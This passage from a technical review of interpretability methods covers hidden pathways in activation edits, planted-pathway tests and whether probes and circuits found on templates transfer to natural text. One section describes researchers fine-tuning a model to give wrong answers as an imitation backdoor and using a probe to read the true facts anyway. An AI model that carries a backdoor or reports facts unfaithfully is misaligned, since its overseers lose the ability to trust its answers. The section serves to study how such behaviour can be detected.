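| Real "drawer" text: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | drawer |
| Real "drawer" text: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | drawer |
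| First "drawer" text after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | suitcase |
| Second "drawer" text after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | suitcase |

The edit adds the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and produces the intended answer in both cases. But in the first case the answer comes entirely from u₃, which is inactive on all real text. A researcher who looked only at the output would count this as evidence about how the network normally locates the passport.

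Because of hidden pathways, an edit can also look perfect in some contexts and break the output in others. In an extended version of the example, the network gives a third answer when an additional number from the context exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 1 on real input but 0.75 after the edit, so the edit breaks the output when the number is between the two. Nobody can test every context to rule out such failures.

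Whether an off-distribution activation is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A researcher who only wants the model to output "suitcase" can ignore how the edit produces that word, but a claim about how the model processes stories depends on it. The paper shows that an extra training objective can keep edited activations closer to real ones without reducing accuracy, if its weight is small. It does not give a general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

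### The subspace illusion

An earlier argument had shown how a search for the right subspace can find a hidden pathway by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is *disconnected*, since the output ignores it. The unit h₂ is *dormant*: it could affect the output but is always 0. Now take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. Swapping h₃ gives y = 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ turns the base activation (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and then

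y = 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The swap copies the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit into the dormant one. The output is exactly right, even though neither unit carries the signal when the network runs normally.

They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2, a 2019 model, using the task on which Sutter and colleagues later tested non-linear maps. A prompt names Mary and John, then stops just before saying who John gave something to, so the next word should be "Mary". The variable was whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and changing it should make the model answer "John". Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, but distributed alignment search found a direction inside it that seemed to hold the variable. The table gives the average reduction in the model's log-odds for the correct name, where 100% would make the two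 names equally likely, and the share of answers that flipped.

| Swapped part | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the layer's output | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

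Swapping everything in the MLP had no useful effect, while swapping one direction in it did. That is strange if the MLP carries the variable, but expected if the direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one. The MLP's last step compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. The direction in the layer's output, by contrast, kept most of its effect without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues recommend this comparison as a check for the illusion.

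Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that the check also rules out directions that everyone accepts. The accepted direction in the toy network is h₃, or (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap with this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ looks illusory too.

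This calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally requires rescaling it to length 1, in which case the swap transfers the whole difference and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here it does the opposite. Rescaling still doesn't fix the toy example, because the direction between h₁ and h₂ leaves a remainder that points the same way and so also passes the check. The check can't distinguish the two directions in a network with only one output number.

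Their broader point still holds. Real inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that don't affect the next step, so a direction the model uses will often have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the toy network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one.

The two teams also read the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues consider flipping 4% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, a failure to find the variable. They note that if the correct name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name would fall by about 50%, but its answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three that each shift the preference by half would together flip the answer.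 When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got nearly the same numbers, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the layer's output. The teams disagreed about how often hidden pathways mislead researchers in practice, and neither could settle the question because nobody knew which successes in a real model came from a hidden pathway.

### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September study by a different Liu and Chen from those who edited colliding objects, got around this by adding the hidden pathways themselves. They used four pretrained models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights: GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, and Qwen2.5-7B from 2024. Each planted unit computes

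a = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and the threshold b lies just above the highest value of u · x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt and leaves the model's answers unchanged. An edit can push the activation over the threshold, and the unit then helps to determine the answer.

The researchers can switch the planted units off to see which edits depend on them. If an edit produces the intended answer, but the answer flips once the units are off, the edit worked through those units rather than the intended route. The study covered 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-activation swaps, differences between averages and several versions of distributed alignment search.

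There were four kinds of pathway. One consisted of new units. Two pushed existing neurons beyond their normal range, one using a single neuron and the other using 64. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

Measuring how far the edited activation lies from real ones failed to catch wrong-route successes. The score in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-route success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

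| Detector | Pathways visible in single neurons | Pathways visible only in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest real activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations towards real patterns | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from real activations often did worse than chance at telling genuine successes from wrong-route ones, because the wrong-route successes were closer. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often takes a larger edit.

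The test that worked looks at what happens after the edit. For every neuron in the later MLPs, they recorded its range on real prompts that lead to the same answer. They then ran the edited model again while holding each neuron within that range, and measured

lost margin / typical margin,

where the margin is the model's preference for its answer over the alternative. If the preference survives, the edit didn't need unusual activity. If it disappears, the answer depended on something that doesn't happen on real input. An edit that later layers ignore scores zero, however far it moves the activation.

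Liu and Chen themselves caution that the pathways in the middle column push neurons out of their normal range, which is exactly what the test detects, so the high scores there are closer to a sanity check than to a fair trial. In the harder case, shown in the last column, moving the later activations towards real patterns before limiting them helped on both Pythia models and on one Qwen task, but left the score near chance for pronouns in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48). Nobody yet has a reliable test for a hidden pathway made of individually normal neurons.

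The study also confirmed that searching for a good edit tends to find hidden pathways. When the team ran distributed alignment search on models with one of the three visible kinds, 81–100% of its successes on pronouns got most of their margin from the planted units. For verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7%. When the team barred the search from the directions that hold the genuine variable, it still had some successes on pronouns, and most of these used the planted units. In such cases, high accuracy after a swap is not evidence about the model's normal mechanism.

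Penalising unusual activity in later layers during the search was tried only in GPT-2, where it cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search could not use the genuine directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes still used the planted units.

### What the test found in ordinary models

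Liu and Chen then applied the range test to the same models with nothing planted. They flagged a success if limiting the later neurons removed more than one typical margin. For the standard kinds of edit, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model or task, and none in Qwen2.5-7B. This is reassuring for most published experiments of this kind.

They also repeated the search that avoids the obvious directions, which are the direction in which activations vary most and the direction an ordinary search had found. The table shows flagged successes from this search. The third task uses the prompts about Mary and John.

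| Unmodified model | Verb agreement | Pronouns | Mary and John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 of 841 | 0 of 780 | 0 of 611 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 of 154 | 10 of 71 | 0 of 206 |

In Pythia, the search succeeded in about a quarter to a third of attempts without any sign of a hidden pathway. GPT-2 gave a similar result on a slightly different version of the third task, where none of the 210 successes were flagged for one. The most likely explanation is that the genuine variable extends over more directions than the search had to avoid, which supports Wu and colleagues.

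The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less reassuring. All its flagged successes came from edits at the last token and involved normally active neurons that the edit had pushed beyond their usual range. Whole-activation swaps at the same place produced no such cases. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't switch off a pathway they didn't insert themselves, and because later layers may react to the limits in ways that exaggerate the loss.

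The zeros are also limited evidence. On models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes of the visible kinds, but at most 2.6% of those that used normal-looking combinations. Ordinary models could therefore contain many pathways of the second kind that the test would miss.

None of these tasks involved a described world. A choice between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she" has only two possible answers, so researchers can easily collect real prompts that lead to the same answer and record each neuron's range. For the passport, they would need many texts in which the location affects the continuation in a comparable way. The test also limits only MLP neurons at the last token, whereas the experiments on binding and belief suggest that models store such facts at earlier words and retrieve them through attention. An edit could therefore pass the test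 even if it put the passport in the suitcase by disturbing that retrieval.

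## Whether findings from templates hold in natural text

Most of the successful edits described so far worked on text researchers had designed. Edits to natural text are hard to score, so researchers could work out a mechanism on templates, where they know the right answers, and then check whether the same mechanism operates in other text.

### What a transfer test requires

Suppose a researcher has used thousands of templated stories to find a direction that encodes the passport's location, the layers where that direction matters, and how large an edit must be to change the encoded location. A transfer test keeps all three fixed and applies them to text that is less and less like the templates. It starts with paraphrases and translations, moves on to longer stories, and ends with passages that people wrote for their own purposes.

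Refitting anything on the new text would spoil the test. A probe retrained on novels may succeed by using a different direction from the one found in templates. Its accuracy would then show that the activations contain the location, but not that the template experiments found the representation the model uses when it reads a novel.

In natural text, a frozen probe may still read the right value (the *readout* transfers), a frozen edit may still change the output as it should (the *edit* transfers), or the model may still go through the same steps (the *mechanism* transfers). One of these can transfer without the others. Suppose that one number in the activation is −1 for "drawer" and +1 for "suitcase" in the templates, and that the probe answers "suitcase" whenever the number is above 0. In novels, the style of the text adds 3 to the number for both locations, so the values become 2 and 4.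 The frozen probe now always answers "suitcase", but adding 2 still changes the model's answer about the passport from "drawer" to "suitcase", so the edit transfers even though the readout doesn't. If the number instead keeps its old values but the model no longer uses it to answer, the readout transfers and the edit fails.

The lookback mechanism transferred to the more varied BigToM stories, but its steps used different subspaces there.

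### Facts read from rewritten stories

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, ran a fairly clean test of whether a readout transfers. Their *propositional probe* turns activations into a list of facts, such as that Greg lives in Peru. They trained it on activations from Tulu-2-13B, a 2023 model built on Llama 2, using passages made from a template. Each passage names two people and gives each one's country, occupation and favourite food, six facts in all. For the tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote such passages as short stories and then translated the stories into Spanish.

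The probe first identifies relevant words. For each country, it uses a vector u, the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. At each token with activation h, it picks the country with the highest u · h, or none if that value is below a threshold. It does the same for names, occupations and foods.

It then decides which country belongs to which person by comparing their binding identifiers, the tags that members of a pair share. To compare the tags at "Greg" and "Peru", the team needed to know which directions hold them. They first erased the difference between the tags in a passage about two people, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a small vector x at one person's name and y at that person's country, and subtracted the same vectors at the other pair. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the correct answers. Without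 any additions it is 0.5. Adding x alone doesn't help, because the two countries still have the same tag. F rises only if x and y match, so the matrix of mixed second derivatives,

H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y,

shows which directions work together. The 50 strongest, out of 5,120, give a measure of how well two activations s and t match:

d(s, t) = sᵀ U S² Uᵀ t.

The columns of U are the 50 directions, and S contains their strengths. The probe assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the highest d.

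Feng and colleagues also edited this subspace, which they had found using passages with only two people. In templated passages with three people, swapping two people's activations within the 50 dimensions exchanged their countries. A subspace that distributed alignment search learned from two-person passages failed to exchange the second and third person.

The table compares the probe with the answers the model gave when the team asked it for each fact.

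| Text | All six facts right: probe | All six facts right: model's answers | Overlap: probe | Overlap: model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten story | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translation | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Overlap is the number of facts in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. Each list has six facts, so if the probe gets one food wrong, the lists share five of seven distinct facts and the overlap is 0.71. When a random subspace replaced the binding subspace, the overlap on templates fell to 0.33, the score for getting three of the six facts right (3/9).

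The probe seems to have lost accuracy mostly because it failed to recognise words, rather than because it matched them wrongly. In Spanish, it found the right names in 92% of passages, countries in 88%, occupations in 74% and foods in 58%. If these errors were independent, it would find all the words in about 35% of passages, and it got the complete list right in 26%. For the English stories, the two figures are 68% and 55%. The matching of people with their attributes therefore carried over fairly well.

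### When the readout and the answer disagree

Feng and colleagues also tested cases where the model answers wrongly. When they put "Always answer the opposite" before the passage, the model answered correctly about all six facts in at most 7% of passages, while the probe's results hardly changed (98%, 55% and 24%). They then fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish passages, to imitate a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. After this, the model's answers had an overlap of 0.00 with the correct facts, compared with 0.68 for the probe.

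The third case was gender bias. In one passage, a nurse lives in Singapore, a chief executive lives in Canada, and the person in Canada is female. The model's answers often followed the stereotype instead of such information. By a later team's estimates from the published chart, the answers were right 100% of the time when the passage fitted the stereotype and 56% when it didn't, while the binding probe was right 93% and 83% of the time. The probe was less biased than the answers, but its drop in accuracy suggests that the stereotype already affects how the model links the words.

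Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a passage faithfully and then report it unfaithfully. This is plausible when the model is told to give the opposite answer, because it has to know the right answer to avoid it. But the probe and the model's answers would also disagree if the probe read information that the model doesn't use to answer. Swapping two people's tags under this instruction would help separate these explanations. If the model uses what the probe reads, its wrong answers should change too. The team swapped tags only in templated passages without such instructions, so the results on stories, translations and wrong answers show what the probe can read, but not whether the model uses it.

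### A grid of entities and relations

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies longer passages in which each entity has several attributes. The same three researchers found the ordering identifier in 2024. In one kind of passage, three products each have a country of manufacture, a country of design, a country of export and a country that bans them. GPT-4o-mini turned lists of these facts into short narratives. In one narrative, a boot is the first product and "designed in" is the second relation, so Jordan, where the boot was designed, belongs in cell (1, 2) of a grid of products and relations.

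The team fitted a linear map W from the activation at each attribute to its two cell numbers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a subspace of two to five dimensions was enough to predict them well, and the activations formed a rough grid. To test whether the model uses the grid, they moved an activation towards a neighbouring cell:

h_new = h + α Wᵀs,

where s is the average difference between the two cells after applying W, and α sets the strength. A typical question took the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Since Sean now lives in Perm, the answer should be the city where Jose now lives. When the team shifted the relation number at "Perm" by one, the score of that city fell and the score of the city in the next cell rose.

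The grid was also fairly stable when the passage changed. The team reordered the attributes of the second and third entities but not the first. This would change the relation number if it recorded only the order of mention within each entity, but not if it recorded the order in which the text first introduced the relations. Maps fitted on reordered passages predicted the original cell numbers with an R² of about 0.8, as did maps transferred in the other direction. Deleting some attributes gave similar results, and edits still shifted the scores as expected in both kinds of altered passage.

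Transfer between subjects was less convincing. Maps fitted on one kind of passage, such as those about people's cities, often predicted cell numbers poorly for another, such as those about products. Dai and colleagues improved the predictions by adding a translation vector to the new activations. For entity e and relation r, it is

Δ(e, r) = average old activation for cell (e, r) − average new activation for cell (e, r).

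A researcher has to know the cell to choose the vector, so the test can succeed even if the new activations contain no information about the cells. For example, if they were all equal to one vector c, adding Δ(e, r) would turn each into the average old activation for its cell, and the map would usually give the right answer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Δ(e, r) may contain cell information, and for some pairs of subjects it predicted the cells better on its own than the new activations did. A single shift for all cells, like the 3 in the passport example, would be a fairer test.

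### More pairs and more text

A mechanism that works for a story with two objects may not be enough for one with 20. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested this in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. Its swaps can distinguish between three ways a model might find an answer.

> Base: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

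> Source: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The team copied the activation at the last token from source to base.

| Information in the copied activation | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| the position of the right pair (second) | jam |
| the name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
| none of these | tea |

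With 20 pairs, position determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from pairs near the expected one. The team captured this in a formula for the score of pair i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the pairs indicated by position, the name and the pointer. N is a bell curve that is wider for pairs in the middle of the list, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. On one task with Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. Position alone, without the bell curve, had worked as an explanation for two or three pairs, but for 20 it scored 0.44, worse than treating all pairs as equally likely (0.50).

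The study then lengthened the prompts by adding sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the pairs. The mix of mechanisms stayed much the same even with ten times as much text, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the name became less useful and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair. Varying the wording of the pairs made little difference. Padding shorter lists to the length of the 20-pair list also changed little, so the number of pairs mattered more than length over that range.

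An edit to the position of the passport's sentence could therefore work in a short template but make the model name a neighbouring object's location in a long story. A real story would probably be harder still, because it would give the model new things to track, and the team wrote the filler to avoid that.

None of these texts describes an object moving, either. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Llama-3.1-70B, like the smaller CodeLlama described earlier, keeps no complete record of the boxes at the last token. Even if a mechanism for linking people with attributes transfers to many static descriptions, it might not explain how a model handles Tom moving the passport.

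### The Mary and John circuit

Research on *circuits* tests the transfer of a mechanism more directly. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when researchers replace all activations outside the set with averages. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found one in GPT-2 small for the prompts about Mary and John. A typical prompt mentions that the two went to a store and stops at "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". The circuit seemed to follow a simple procedure of finding the names, ruling out the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

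This procedure gives no answer if both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests such prompts by adding "Mary was happy" in the middle, and then also "Mary sat on a bench". The table shows the preference for Mary, as log P(Mary) − log P(John), and the circuit's preference divided by the model's. A ratio of 1 means the circuit matches the model.

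| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model still preferred Mary, but less strongly each time. One of its important attention heads divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The circuit's preference stayed high because the researchers had kept only the connections that mattered on the original prompts, and none of those could detect a repeated Mary. The circuit could rule out only John, which happened to be the right name to rule out in every prompt.

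Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the altered prompts. These reused every component of the old circuit and shared 92% and 85% of their connections with it, and the added connections came from the extra words. The team considers this surprisingly good generalisation, which is true of the components but not of the procedure that was supposed to explain the behaviour. A researcher who checked only whether the frozen circuit still gave the right answers would have mistaken its artificial success for evidence of transfer.

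### Neurons that change their meaning

A readout can also look convincing in one collection of text and mean something else in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that produced the highest values in individual neurons (single numbers in BERT's final activation). For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things such as a business card out of a pocket or briefcase.

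Across four collections of sentences, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct apparent meanings each. Readers found a common theme in more than 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets, so each interpretation would have looked well supported to someone who studied only one collection. Random directions produced themes about as often as neurons did.

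Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to each collection occupying its own region of the activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences with a neuron's highest values in one region can therefore share a theme unrelated to the top sentences elsewhere. They also measured whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia collections, but in the same direction in both for only about 6%.

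The study covered one old model, read whole sentences from a single vector, and made no edits. Still, Dai and colleagues' maps gave varying results in 2026, which suggests that newer models have a similar problem. Researchers who find a direction for the passport's location in travel templates should test it on other topics before giving it a general name.

### Prompts the model gets right

Many experiments keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. The lookback experiments on belief did this, and so did the analysis of the 63 sentence pairs that ALBERT solved. This is reasonable because an edit can't be expected to turn one right answer into another if the model didn't give the first. But the filter makes a reliable mechanism look more common than it is.

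Suppose a model tracks the passport in 60 of 100 templated stories and is always right in those. In the other 40, it names the last place mentioned, which is right half the time. It answers 80 stories correctly, and tracking accounts for 75% of them. In natural text, the model might track the passport in only 20 of 100 stories and use the shortcut in the other 80, again being right half the time. Tracking then accounts for 20 of 60 correct answers, or 33%, though the model uses it in only 20% of stories. If a mechanism is always right, keeping only correct answers divides its share by the model's accuracy. At ALBERT's rate of 31.5%, such a mechanism could be used in a tenth of the pairs and account for almost a third of those that remain.

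A filter that drops passages the model gets wrong is a particular problem for transfer tests, because models usually do worse on harder text and the filter removes more of it. Even the propositional probes depend on a model that can reliably answer questions about a passage, yet Tulu got all six facts right in only 40% of the Spanish passages. Some of the probe's errors there may come from the model misunderstanding the passage.

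*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused the prompts about Mary and John, partly because GPT-2 small gets some of them wrong, and compared the model's activations on successes and failures. The model was right on 79.7% of prompts, so a study that kept only correct answers would have ignored about a fifth of the data. A good account of the mechanism should also predict which wrong answers the model gives. *Mixing Mechanisms* does this for errors where imprecise information about position leads the model to a neighbouring pair.

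### How close the tests have come to ordinary text

Dai and colleagues went one step beyond generated passages by using Re-DocRED, a collection of human-written documents that researchers later labelled with relations between the things mentioned. They fitted a new map on some documents and used it to predict cell numbers in others. The predictions were better for the 50 documents most similar to the training documents than for the 50 least similar.

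This tested only the readout, with a map refitted on the new text. The labels also allow a confound, because a map could predict them by tracking how far into the document each attribute occurs. In the published example, about an American politician called Bill Cole, the year of birth, nationality, party and office have relation numbers 1 to 4 in the order they appear. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not investigated how far the grid holds in naturally occurring text.

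The table shows the most natural text that these studies reached for findings about links between entities and their attributes.

| What was tested | Most natural text | Refitted on that kind of text? |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | stories and Spanish translations by GPT-3.5-turbo | no |
| Readout | documents that people wrote | yes |
| Effect of an edit | stories by GPT-4o-mini | yes |
| Mechanism | lists with varied wording, or with long stretches of filler | no, the swaps used whole activations |

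None of these studies took an edit found on templates and applied it unchanged to a passage that someone had written for another purpose.
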